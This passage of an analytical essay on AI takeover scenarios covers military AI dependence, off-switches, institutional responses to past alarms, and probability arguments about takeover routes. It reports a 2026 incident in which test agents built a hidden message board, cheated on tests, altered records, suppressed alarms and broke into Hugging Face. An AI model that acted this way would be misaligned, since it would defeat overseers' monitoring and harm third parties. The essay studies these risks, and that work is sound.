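The Army's Shadow drone programme shows how several of these combine. In 2006 a brigade in Iraq paired drones with Apache helicopters, and its commander said the share of successful missions rose from 80 per cent to as much as 95. In 2014 the Army began to pair Apaches with the Shadow, which took a long time to launch and couldn't fly in some weather the helicopters could. Units started leaving the drone behind when they deployed. Officers had few ways to report that it wasn't working and good career reasons not to, so the programme lasted until 2025.

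The Army can take years to make even a change that involves no technology. It began work on a new fitness test in 2013 and settled on one in 2025.

Steckler also reports cases that went quickly. A small company, SpektreWorks, won a $30 million contract in the summer of 2025 for LUCAS, an attack drone copied from an Iranian design, and it was flying in combat less than a year later. Ukraine has cut its approval time for new drones from one or two years to as little as two weeks. These drones are cheap, and Ukraine is fighting for its existence, but the handover scenarios also describe a frightened country. Steckler says the political and bureaucratic barriers would weaken in such a country and the industrial ones would last longest. The industrial barriers are also specific to the United States, because China supplies over 80 per cent of the world's commercial drones and wouldn't have to find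 substitutes for its own parts.

Unlike the October essay, the Carnegie study aims to speed up the military's adoption of AI. In it, Steckler asks the Pentagon to lower many of the barriers that make a takeover look remote, while keeping strict testing and human accountability for the use of force. In May 2025, however, the Pentagon cut the staff of its weapons-testing office by nearly 74 per cent.

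### Advice, weapons and dependence

"Military AI" covers systems that advise people, systems that operate weapons, and systems that an army can no longer do without. A takeover in which people hand over control first requires the third kind, but most of the evidence of fast adoption is about systems that advise people.

That evidence is strong. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that in the 2026 war with Iran, American commanders used Claude through Maven, Palantir's targeting platform, to generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Strikes came more than twice as fast as at the start of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. An official quoted by Steckler said the military had once processed fewer than 100 targets a day, computer vision raised this to 1,000, and adding Claude raised it to 5,000.

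Other armed forces have similar tools. The Belfer Center mentions Israel's Lavender and Gospel systems and notes that general-purpose models make military AI affordable for smaller states. Militaries are also starting to use AI for planning. *The Machine Staff* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) describes an AI system at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada whose task was to draw up courses of action.

Faster targeting did not win the war against Iran. The campaign carried out 13,000 strikes in 38 days, or about 340 a day, although the software could process 5,000 targets a day. Aircraft, munitions and human decisions presumably limited the pace. Arquilla (2026), in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, judges that air power failed strategically even with AI's help.

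Advice can still turn into control if people approve whatever the AI recommends. Kane and Chaudhry warn that fluent recommendations with precise coordinates will encourage automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine. A rule that a human must approve every strike doesn't set the number of reviewers, which partly determines how much the check is worth. At 5,000 targets a day, one desk staffed around the clock would have 17 seconds for each target, while a hundred reviewers working eight-hour shifts would have nearly ten minutes.

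Systems that operate weapons are much less advanced. In Ukraine, according to figures Steckler cites, AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones that reach their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent, and one company sells a guidance module for $300. But every drone still needs at least one human pilot, and Ukraine trained more than 50,000 pilots in 2025. The AI on board is mostly narrow software that recognises a target or holds a course. Taking over an American AI company wouldn't give an AI control of these drones.

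Events in 2026 provide mixed evidence about the military's dependence on AI. Until the spring, Anthropic was the only company that could supply advanced AI to the Pentagon's most secret networks, which left the Pentagon in a precarious position. After a dispute with Anthropic over limits on military use of Claude, the Pentagon raised the number of authorised suppliers to eight on 1 May. The targeting figures also suggest that the military could have carried on without Claude. Losing it would have cut capacity from 5,000 targets a day to 1,000, still about three times the average number of strikes. The comparison is rough because many listed targets are never struck.

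The historical examples are less reassuring about whether a military could remove AI later. In his October essay, Steckler notes that American nuclear forces used floppy disks from the 1970s until 2019, and that some cavalry units still had horses in the 1940s. He offers these as evidence that the military adopts new technology slowly, but they are equally good evidence that it gets rid of old technology slowly. His Carnegie study describes officers who resist a change and then refuse to abandon it once they have made it. An army like that might take twenty years to become dependent on AI and another twenty to stop. Slow adoption gives people more time to reconsider before they depend on AI, but it doesn't make that dependence easier to reverse.

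### Countermeasures during a handover

Because a handover is gradual and mostly public, people have several ways to limit it. Each puts those who use it at a disadvantage against competitors who don't.

Militaries could keep manual control, with trained crews and equipment that works offline. In Ukraine, the main pressure against this is jamming. Cutting the radio link between pilot and drone disables the drone, so both sides want drones that can operate autonomously. But many Ukrainian units instead connect drones to their pilots with fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming can't block. Competition pushed them towards a solution that kept a human in charge. The cable limits a drone's range, so this won't work for every weapon.

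Off-switches have the same problem. A drone that ignores outside signals so that an enemy can't jam it may also miss an order from its own side to shut down. An enemy who stole the codes could disable a whole army, which gives generals a reason to make the switch hard to use. Once hospitals and food supplies run on AI, a government could have a working switch but be unable to bear the consequences of using it. A switch is most useful in a country that has kept enough human capacity to get by without AI for a few months.

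Buying AIs from several suppliers protects an army against the failure of one, but it helps much less if all the AIs have the same fault. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra points out that companies train their systems in broadly similar ways, and that misaligned American and Chinese military AIs might cooperate even if they had different aims. She also doubts that suppliers would stay level. If AI makes research ten times as fast, a three-month lead amounts to two and a half years of progress at the ordinary pace. Governments could try to keep several companies level, but a closer race leaves each company less time to make its AI safe.

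She therefore prefers two other rules. The first would require companies to sell any model they use internally, so that none could keep a superior AI to itself. The second would require them to train their models to obey the law rather than the company. An outside body would need to verify compliance with both. The sales rule is mainly meant to stop companies from grabbing power, and it could make dependence worse by giving everyone the newest model at once. The training rule would help against a rogue AI only if the training worked.

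The most direct countermeasure is to refuse to automate the army, but this is where the pressure from rivals is greatest. The US Army War College's War Room (2024) argues that authoritarian governments have an extra reason to automate, because human soldiers may turn against the regime. Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, told Luisa Rodriguez that a total ban was unrealistic given the military incentives. But he rejected the description of a spending race, since AI takes up only about 1 per cent of the American defence budget. He described a competition over which military can adopt the technology better.

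Suppose, using invented numbers, that a government rates the outcome at 10 if neither side automates, 8 if only its own side does (its AI might prove disloyal), 5 if both do, and 0 if only the rival does. If it thinks the rival will hold back with probability *q*, the expected value is 10*q* for holding back and 8*q* + 5(1 − *q*) for automating, so holding back is better only if *q* is above about 71 per cent. A government that took the danger from its own AI more seriously would need less confidence that its rival would hold back, and inspections could increase that confidence. The agreement on nuclear launches suggests that rivals can hold back together, though neither gave up much by keeping a human in that decision. Autonomous drones that keep working despite jamming would be harder to give up.

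### Whether people are still passive in this version

In a handover scenario, people buy robots because robots are cheaper, and they arm drones because a rival has armed its own. By the time anyone wants to fight the AI, these decisions have removed the means to do so. This is a reply to the complaint that nobody in the story tries the off-switch. Critics can also check how much an army has automated and how long it would take to adapt to working without AI.

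Alexander's scenario explains why people would automate a great deal, but it depends on them automating nearly everything. Competition is a weaker explanation for that, since an army gains little by replacing its last guards and engineers and loses a safeguard against a fault in the machines. If the American armed forces replaced nine-tenths of their troops, more than 200,000 people would remain. They would probably lose a battle against the robots, but they might not have to fight one if they were already stationed at the datacentres and power stations, with equipment that worked without AI and orders to shut everything down at the first sign of an attack. The scenario requires that no government leaves such a force in place, or that the AI finds a way round it.

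## Human passivity and the record of institutional responses

Stationing soldiers at datacentres, ready to cut the power, requires a government to act on a danger before anything has gone badly wrong. Many takeover scenarios assume that no government would act that early. Schubert (2016), in *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk*, argues that people make such assumptions too readily. For example, Marx thought the ruling classes would fail to prevent a revolution, and later forecasters expected the world to run out of one resource after another. In most such cases, Schubert writes, there could have been a catastrophe if people hadn't worked hard to prevent it. He calls the tendency to overlook that work sleepwalk bias.

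Schubert suggests two causes. Extending a trend is easier than working out how people will react to it, and people also confuse predictions with warnings. A prediction such as "this will probably kill us" should already allow for what people will do, unlike a warning such as "this will kill us unless we act." He thinks the prediction may be better at getting people to act, because people know that somebody will do something and can easily dismiss a warning about what happens if nobody does.

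A frightening prediction can therefore turn out false because people act on it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a disaster has a 60 per cent chance if nobody worries, and that publishing a forecast of *p* cuts the chance to 0.6 × (1 − 0.8*p*). A forecast of 60 per cent would lower the risk to 31 per cent, while a forecast of 10 per cent would lower it only to 55. Only a forecast of about 41 per cent would match the resulting risk. If people instead ignored every forecast below 50 per cent, and cut the risk to 10 per cent in response to any forecast of 50 per cent or more, no forecast could be right.

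*Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* recommends making conditional predictions to avoid this problem, such as the chance of disaster if a company keeps using a model that has failed its safety tests. *AI 2027* comes fairly close to doing this, because its two endings split at a vote on whether to keep using such a model.

Schubert presents sleepwalk bias as one consideration among several. He says that people who study existential risk have thought about such issues for a long time and may even have overcorrected. He also warns that optimism can defeat itself, since people who expect others to react may do less themselves. Commenters on his post readily listed disasters that people foresaw but failed to stop, including the Second World War and the collapse of major fisheries. One commenter noted that finding out how often this happens would take a representative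 sample of past warnings, which is hard to collect. There is therefore no good estimate, and both sides mostly argue from favourite examples.

### What people do in *AI 2027*

"Passive" can describe different kinds of people in these stories. Some do nothing about a danger they could see. Some act sensibly on false information, like the doctors who use Sable to design cancer treatments. Others see the danger but act too late or spend their effort fighting one another. Schubert argues against stories in which people do nothing. Evidence that humans respond vigorously to danger is no reason to doubt a story in which people are deceived about where the danger is, and only a weak reason to doubt one in which they can't agree on what to do.

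*AI 2027* contains hardly anyone who does nothing, at least until late 2027.

| When | What people do | Why it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2026 | Ten thousand people protest against AI in Washington | Too few, too early |
| Early 2027 | After Chinese spies steal a model, the White House tightens OpenBrain's security and authorises cyberattacks on its Chinese rival | Conflict: the effort goes into the race |
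| September 2027 | The safety team catches Agent-4 and asks the company to suspend it | The team can't make the decision itself |
| October 2027 | A whistleblower leaks the memo, Congress issues subpoenas, foreign leaders demand a pause | Conflict: the committee votes 6–4 to continue |
| November 2027 | The Chinese leader offers concessions for a treaty | Conflict: the American president refuses |
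| 2028 to 2030 | Officials take Agent-5's advice and the public accepts the robots | Deception |

The charge of sleepwalk bias fits the last row best. In October a fifth of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem. Within months that alarm has faded, or has stopped mattering. *AI 2027* attributes this to the quick fixes that removed the warning signs, a booming economy, and Agent-5's political skill. But a critic can fairly ask why none of those subpoenas leads to a law or a court order that stops the company. Answering that requires looking at how institutions have behaved after real alarms.

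### "We who are about to die don't want to"

In 2020 a LessWrong essay, *Coronavirus as a test-run for X-risks*, drew a hopeful lesson from the first months of Covid. It argued that governments and individuals plan no better than pessimists think, but that they react late and drastically to an immediate danger, more strongly than many people expect. They can't keep this up once the danger seems less pressing. The essay called this the Morituri Nolumus Mori effect, after a joke in a Terry Pratchett Discworld novel: "We who are about to die don't want to".

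The evidence is a list of forecasts about COVID-19 that turned out too gloomy. On 1 March 2020 Wei Dai, a regular contributor to the site, predicted that 190 to 760 million people would die. Behavioural scientists advising the British government were nearly certain that too few people would obey a strict lockdown, but compliance was higher than expected. Lockdowns brought the reproduction number R down to between 0.6 and 0.8 in much of Europe, and R stayed near 1 even where governments did little.

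The essay attributes that last figure to a control system, like a thermostat, in which people stayed home when cases rose and went out again when cases fell.

The essay acknowledges that some early forecasts were wrong simply because doctors had overestimated how many infected people would need a hospital. The essay also predicted that infections would level off well below the textbook herd immunity threshold of about 75 per cent, but by the end of 2022 three in four Americans had caught Covid. Countermeasures mainly delayed infections. The delay was very valuable, but only because people were making vaccines in the meantime, so most of those Americans caught the disease after vaccines had become available.

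People need some measure of a threat to adjust their behaviour to it. In 2020 they adjusted because newspapers printed the number of Covid cases every day. An AI that is preparing in secret produces no such number, so this effect gives little help at that stage. It should help much more after an open attack, or after a weaker AI has acted too early and failed.

Another weakness, according to commenters, is that staying at home in a pandemic protects the person who does it, so nobody had to be persuaded to sacrifice for strangers, whereas a company that stops training a dangerous model could still have its employees killed by a rival's model. Another commenter thought a panicked ban on AI would last several years at most, because by then developers might be within a factor of ten or a hundred of superintelligence and better algorithms would soon close the gap.

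The essay sketches how the effect might play out with AI. Warning signs increase slightly every day for a couple of years, nobody learns from small disasters, and officials say there is nothing to worry about. Then everyone suddenly panics and bans things, just before the crisis "or, possibly, right when it is already too late".

### Covid, the ozone layer and the year 2000

The Covid pandemic offers evidence both for and against the view that institutions respond quickly to a new threat. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome on 11 January 2020. The first volunteer received an experimental American vaccine on 16 March, and Britain began vaccinating the public on 8 December, 332 days after the genome appeared. No vaccine against a new disease had ever come so fast. But testing went badly. The American government's test kits, sent out in early February, were faulty, and regulators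 didn't let other laboratories use their own tests freely until 29 February. Italy locked down the whole country on 9 March, and Britain followed two weeks later.

Governments' preparations since COVID-19 give more support to the defenders of takeover scenarios. The pandemic gave governments strong reason to prepare for a worse one, but the member states of the World Health Organization adopted a pandemic agreement only in May 2025, and the American stockpile of masks is still far too small for the kind of outbreak that worries RAND's researchers.

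That neglect casts doubt on an argument by the philosopher Will MacAskill, quoted in *Coronavirus as a test-run for X-risks*. Before the pandemic, he said he thought existential disasters were relatively unlikely, partly because people would have to be very irrational to let one happen. Even if Americans cared only about their own 300 million lives, he said, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth many trillions of dollars to them. At $10 million a life, a common figure in American regulation, that reduction is worth $30 trillion. No government has spent anything like that. Either officials don't believe the risk is real, or they don't behave as MacAskill's calculation assumes.

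The treaty that saved the ozone layer is the usual example of people acting in time. In June 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, warned that chlorofluorocarbons, the gases in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, thirteen years after that warning but only 28 months after British scientists reported the hole over Antarctica. Most of the delay came before people could see the damage on a map. The protocol originally required only cuts, but later amendments required a complete phase-out.

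Programmers had warned since the 1970s that software that stored years as two digits would fail in 2000. Most large organisations began repairs in the second half of the 1990s and spent hundreds of billions of dollars. Very little broke on 1 January. Sceptics point out that countries that had done much less, such as Italy, also got through without much trouble, so some of the money was probably wasted. The repairs were still a success in one relevant way, because thousands of organisations did tedious, expensive work before anyone had suffered.

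The threats in these three cases were unable to plan. Chlorofluorocarbons could not evade measurement, and the year 2000 deadline did not move in response to software repairs. The coronavirus did adapt, and the Omicron variant of late 2021 spread easily among vaccinated people, but it adapted through random mutation and could not anticipate future vaccines.

Violations of the ozone treaty are a slightly better comparison, because the violators were trying to avoid notice. Emissions of one banned gas began rising after 2012, largely because factories in eastern China were making it illegally. Scientists reported the rise in 2018, and by 2019 emissions had fallen sharply. It is encouraging that a monitoring network detected the violations, but detection took about six years, and the violators had no way to tamper with the instruments.

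### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data online. The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was testing how well they could find and exploit software flaws. It ran the tests in a supposedly isolated environment, with some of the usual safeguards deliberately switched off.

In May, according to OpenAI's technical report, an agent that couldn't find a file it needed left a note on a shared server asking others to upload it. Other agents found such notes and began writing their own, until they had an improvised message board. OpenAI closed the board without its senior security staff understanding what it was for, and agents set up another on 8 July. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and copied four private collections of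 code, looking for material that would help them pass their tests.

OpenAI had several chances to stop this.

| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet without permission | The board stayed in use |
| 27 June | An alarm led responders to the tests and the message board | On-call staff advised that the tests didn't need to stop |
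| 5 July | Investigators found that agents had gained administrator control of a server | Took the server offline and blocked the known weaknesses; tests resumed on 7 July |
| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced a break-in by an unknown AI | Asked, as a customer, whether OpenAI's own data was affected |
| 19–20 July | Another alarm, about agents inside OpenAI's own systems, led to stolen Hugging Face credentials | Stopped the tests and told Hugging Face |

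OpenAI (2026) told the public on 21 July. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible and of models derived from it.

The first real containment came 55 days after the first sighting. Nearly all of that time passed before staff understood what they were looking at, and they then took about a day to start shutting things down. The staff who dealt with the alarm on 27 June knew that agents were using a message board, but apparently took it for odd behaviour in a hacking test, where odd behaviour is expected. If they had stopped the tests that day, the attack two weeks later would probably not have happened.

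OpenAI's repairs in early July are uncomfortably similar to the quick fixes in *AI 2027*. OpenAI blocked the weaknesses it had found and restarted the tests, but the agents had a new message board a day later.

Hugging Face did much better. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that an AI system sorting security alerts first spotted the intrusion. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it. The company then used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. The commercial models it tried first refused to help because their safeguards, which are themselves a countermeasure, couldn't distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone planning one. The company instead used a Chinese model it could run on its own machines. This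 is roughly the kind of defence Buterin hopes for, in which the victim has an AI that the attacker doesn't control.

METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, also examined the agents' behaviour, sending three people to OpenAI's premises for six days (beSpacific, 2026). *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the second message board and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents had worked out how to cheat on the tests within four hours. They mistakenly believed that an automatic scorer would disqualify obvious cheats, and the most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how that scorer worked. Some agents tried to alter records of what they had done, and some ended their own runs early to gather information for the others.

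But the agents rarely seemed interested in deceiving people, and nothing in the findings suggests that they wanted power for its own sake, so the break-in is poor evidence that an AI would attempt a takeover. It is better evidence of how people respond. These agents discussed their cheating in plain language on a company server, and the company still took almost eight weeks to understand what it was seeing. It would presumably have taken longer with an AI that was trying to stay hidden.

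The investigators looked almost only at the week from 7 to 13 July, and their agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of how well its safeguards had worked. The account of the missed alarms in May and June therefore comes from OpenAI alone. The account embarrasses the company, which makes it more believable, but nobody outside OpenAI has checked whether it is complete. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the work. METR has documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies.

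### What courts and legislators did by December

Pressure on OpenAI grew quickly. Within three days of the announcement, Fortune (2026) reported that executives at other AI companies wanted to know more about how the hack had happened. Fifteen state attorneys general ordered OpenAI in early August to preserve its records, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). The Iowa Attorney General, who led the group, said the group believed OpenAI's failure to make its products safe put their states at imminent risk. On 24 August, the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced a subpoena.

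California went furthest, beginning a formal investigation in September and suing on 16 November, 118 days after OpenAI's announcement. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes the state's claim that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The state also says OpenAI hasn't answered its detailed questions. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the state wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI company has found, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

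According to the suit, OpenAI also disclosed in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alarms and switch off monitoring. More than two months after promising to watch its agents better, the company was still finding gaps in its monitoring, though it found and reported this problem itself.

On 23 July, two days after the announcement, members of Congress introduced two bills. The FRONTIER Act covers audits and reporting by the largest AI developers. The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the ability to shut their systems down and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. The department would have to write the rules within 90 days of the bill becoming law. Defying an emergency order could cost a company $20 million a day.

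The Kill Switch bill would not have covered the Hugging Face break-in that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) explains that the bill applies to systems a company offers to others, and to incidents outside structured testing. The attack began inside a test, with a model OpenAI had never released.

The institutional response then slowed. In September the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI called for slower AI development. *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (WLRN, 2026) reports that President Trump dismissed these calls and described the idea that AI would take over and destroy the world as a "hoax", while the Speaker of the House said Congress couldn't rush. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that senators were negotiating a bill that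 would give the federal government that power but also override state AI laws. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Senator Schiff wrote that it was fair to ask whether Congress was asleep at the wheel.

Part of the delay is procedural. A large AI bill from June would have had to go through as many as eight House committees, so its sponsors split it into eleven bills. In July, the science committee passed the ones sent to it, but by mid-September none had reached the floor. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) quotes one sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, calling this "a frustratingly slow process". Another bill, introduced in November, would make developers submit powerful models for government review before release. But if officials miss the 30-day deadline, or 60 days with an extension, the company may release the model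 anyway, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares the three major proposals that existed by 4 December, none of which had become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models.

- A revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, add that it would expand incident reporting and make companies disclose how far AI is building new AI.
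- Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and could limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

Requiring approval before release would not have affected a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. Evaluators inside the company might have helped if they had read the message board and understood it better than the on-call staff did.

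The public favours regulating AI much more strongly than Congress does. Even before the break-in, 65 per cent of Americans told the Annenberg Public Policy Center that the government had done too little to regulate AI (Hendrix, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, 2026). In October, AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) found that 64 per cent thought AI was developing too fast and only 8 per cent too slowly. The two polls used different questions, so comparing them can't show whether the break-in changed anyone's mind. In November the Democrats won both houses of Congress. Lau and colleagues cite an exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice, though many of them may have been thinking about their electricity bills.

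House members of both parties have also set up a caucus to act as a rapid-response group when AI systems go wrong. It cannot issue orders, but it should shorten the time Congress takes to work out what has happened.

AI companies have begun to propose limits on themselves. On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI suggested that companies agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise the limit only when they can show adequate safeguards (The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). They proposed to measure ability by how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published his company's figures and offered to cooperate, but argued that the measure misses much of a model's ability and would be easy to game. The companies were discussing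 how to measure ability, but had not yet agreed on the limit or on who would enforce it.

### Stopping one model and slowing an industry

The quick responses after July were those that one organisation could carry out alone. Hugging Face closed the hole in its own systems, OpenAI shut down its own model, and two members of Congress can introduce a bill at any time. Rules binding every developer needed agreement among people with different interests, and no such law existed 137 days after OpenAI's announcement.

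OpenAI's shutdown is the best evidence the critics have. In *AI 2027*, a company called OpenBrain and its government catch a model, Agent-4, misbehaving and vote to keep using it. OpenAI stopped its model within days. But its decision was much easier, because only a small number of its researchers used the prototype, whereas OpenBrain relies on Agent-4 in a close race with China. OpenAI also did not abandon a model family after one of its models helped break into the company's own systems on 19 July. Its report mentions that its next model, Astra, comes from that family, though OpenAI says the later stages of the two models' training differed.

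This record counts heavily against scenarios in which people watch an AI attack them and do nothing. But it supports scenarios in which an AI prepares quietly, because people at OpenAI saw the signs three times before the attack. Twice they let the agents carry on, and the third time they restarted the tests within two days. They will be more suspicious next time, but they will also have many more agents to watch, and the company will have greater need of the agents' work.

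If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act in January 2027, most of its measures would begin in July 2028, two years after the break-in. That is too late if Christiano is right to fear an AI that could overthrow the government within a year, but quite early if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the large effects of AI will take decades.

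## Many routes to takeover against many obstacles

A law that let officials shut down a dangerous AI would be one more obstacle to a takeover. Critics of takeover scenarios tend to list such obstacles, multiply the AI's chances of getting past each one, and get a tiny probability. Defenders list the ways around them and conclude that at least one would probably work.

The critics argue that takeover is unlikely because many conditions must all hold (a conjunctive argument), while the defenders argue that it is likely because any one of several routes would produce it (a disjunctive argument). The Effective Altruism Forum's *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* points out that real disasters can combine the two forms. For example, a disaster might happen if two conditions both hold, or if a third holds alone.

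There are several routes to takeover, and each has several obstacles. Critics can therefore be right that any particular story is very improbable, and defenders can also be right that takeover is a good deal more probable than any one story.

### Chains of conditions

Steckler makes this argument about military power. He grants that each obstacle he describes is easy to dismiss, because an AI might overcome it. But he thinks the "compounding unlikelihood" of all the necessary events makes the worst scenarios improbable by default. He gives no probabilities. He describes three ways for an AI to gain military power, so his argument holds only if the AI would have to overcome many obstacles on each.

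In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith assigned probabilities to a chain of conditions ending by 2070 in an existential catastrophe, meaning one that destroys humanity's long-term potential. He wasn't trying to show that the danger is negligible. Each probability assumes that the conditions above it hold.

| Condition | Carlsmith's probability |
|---|---|
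| People can affordably build AIs that plan, understand their situation and beat the best humans at tasks that bring power | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some misaligned AIs seek power in very harmful ways | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
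| The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5 per cent. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent.

Most of what people would do to stop a takeover in progress affects the fifth condition. If Carlsmith thought people would defeat nine in ten such AI bids for power, that 40 per cent would become 10 and, with his other numbers unchanged, the total would fall to 1.3 per cent. If he assumed away this part of the human response, so that people always lost, the total would rise to 13 per cent, two and a half times his original estimate.

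### Lists and graphs of routes

The researcher Kaj Sotala agrees with critics that the usual story has too many specific details to be likely. In his chapter *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, he responds by looking for alternatives at every stage. An AI might escape from its developer, but Sotala's 2018 summary of the chapter also describes developers who release it because of competition or because they trust it. A confined AI could still run a company if its advice had never been wrong and no employee wanted to risk their job by ignoring it. An AI also might not need to be superintelligent if it had great skill in one crucial area, such as hacking or manipulating people.

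Some of Sotala's routes lead to a disaster short of takeover. In one, many weak AIs attack because each fears that a stronger rival will act first, and people contain them only after catastrophic damage. He counts ten million deaths as a catastrophe. Including such routes raises the probability of catastrophe but not of takeover.

Sotala's routes also overlap. In an earlier essay, *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (2016), he listed four ways for AIs to gain a decisive advantage and noted that they weren't mutually exclusive. For example, an AI that had gradually acquired a lot of power might then find a way to improve itself suddenly.

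A graph can show this overlap better than a list. *Attack graphs for AI takeover* (Morgan S, November 2026) borrows a method that computer-security experts use to track an attacker's options. An attack graph has a point for each intermediate goal, with arrows to the goals it makes possible. Any path from the starting point to the final goal is a route.

Suppose a graph has three stages with four options at each, and any option leads to any option at the next stage. It contains 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 routes but only 12 intermediate goals. People could close all 64 routes by blocking the four options at any one stage. If some stage had only one option, blocking that option would be enough.

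Morgan S also separates an AI's abilities from the equipment it starts with. An AI in charge of a large robot army might need to do little more than disable its off switch. When people hand equipment to an AI, they can remove several obstacles to takeover at once.

### A worked example

Suppose a route has six obstacles, and the AI has a 50 per cent chance of overcoming each. Its chance of completing the route is 0.5⁶, or about 1.6 per cent. If there are more routes, the chance that at least one succeeds depends on how many obstacles they share.

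| How the routes are related | Chance that at least one of 10 succeeds | With 100 routes |
|---|---|---|
| All independent | 1 − (1 − 0.5⁶)¹⁰ = 15% | 79% |
| Three of the six obstacles are common to every route | 0.5³ × [1 − (1 − 0.5³)¹⁰] = 9% | 12.5% |
| They stand or fall together | 0.5⁶ = 1.6% | 1.6% |

In the middle row, the AI must get past the three common obstacles on every route. It has a 12.5 per cent chance of doing that, so adding routes cannot raise the total chance of takeover above that figure.

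Countermeasures reduce the chance of takeover most when they strengthen the obstacles that all the routes share. If people halve the AI's chance of getting past one shared obstacle, the total chance of takeover falls by half, from 9.2 to 4.6 per cent. If they completely close one of the ten routes, it falls only to 8.7 per cent. They would have to close six or seven routes to halve the total.

Air filters help only against routes that use airborne pathogens. Being able to cut the power to datacentres helps against nearly every route that begins before robots run the power stations. Monitoring inside AI companies also helps against many routes, but it does little against an AI that people have already put in charge of an army.

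The results depend heavily on the invented 50 per cent. If the AI has a 30 per cent chance at each obstacle, ten independent routes give it less than a 1 per cent chance in total. If it has a 70 per cent chance at each, the total is 71 per cent. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, explains why it may be more honest to give a range than a single figure. Most uncertainty about AI is like the uncertainty about a die that has a star on one face and perhaps on three others. The chance of rolling a star is somewhere between 1/6 and 4/6, and no calculation can narrow that range without a look at the faces.

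### How multiplying and listing can mislead

Nate Soares, who commented on a draft of Carlsmith's report in 2021, objects to multiplying the probabilities of many stages because the result tends to be too low. In August 2015, for example, the statistician Nate Silver described six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. A 50 per cent chance at each stage gave Trump about a 2 per cent chance overall, but he won the nomination.

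One win doesn't prove that 2 per cent was wrong, but there is a mistake that such calculations invite. A candidate who survives five stages has shown that he is stronger than people thought, so his chance at the sixth should be higher. The same goes for an AI. Suppose that it is equally likely to be strong, with a 90 per cent chance at every obstacle, or weak, with a 10 per cent chance. Its average chance at any one obstacle is still 50 per cent. But its chance of getting past all six is

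0.5 × 0.9⁶ + 0.5 × 0.1⁶ = 27%,

about seventeen times the figure for independent obstacles.

Each of Carlsmith's probabilities already assumes that the earlier conditions hold, so the dispute with him is about whether the later probabilities are high enough. A reader can also count the same doubt twice. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) rearranges his premises and lists as a separate precondition that some AIs know what they are and whether they are still in training. Carlsmith's first condition covers much of this. Someone who added it as a seventh condition, at 50 per cent, would halve his total without new evidence.

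Critics make a matching complaint about disjunctive arguments, that routes are easy to invent. A writer can always add another by varying the last one, without having to show that either would work. Such additions may also add little to the chance of takeover. In the example of the strong-or-weak AI, ten routes raise its chance of success from 27 to 50 per cent, but ninety more add almost nothing, because a strong AI has nearly always succeeded by then and a weak one fails at them all. The outcome in this example depends on whether the AI is strong compared with people's defences, which a longer list of obstacles or routes cannot settle.

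### Humanity's routes to survival

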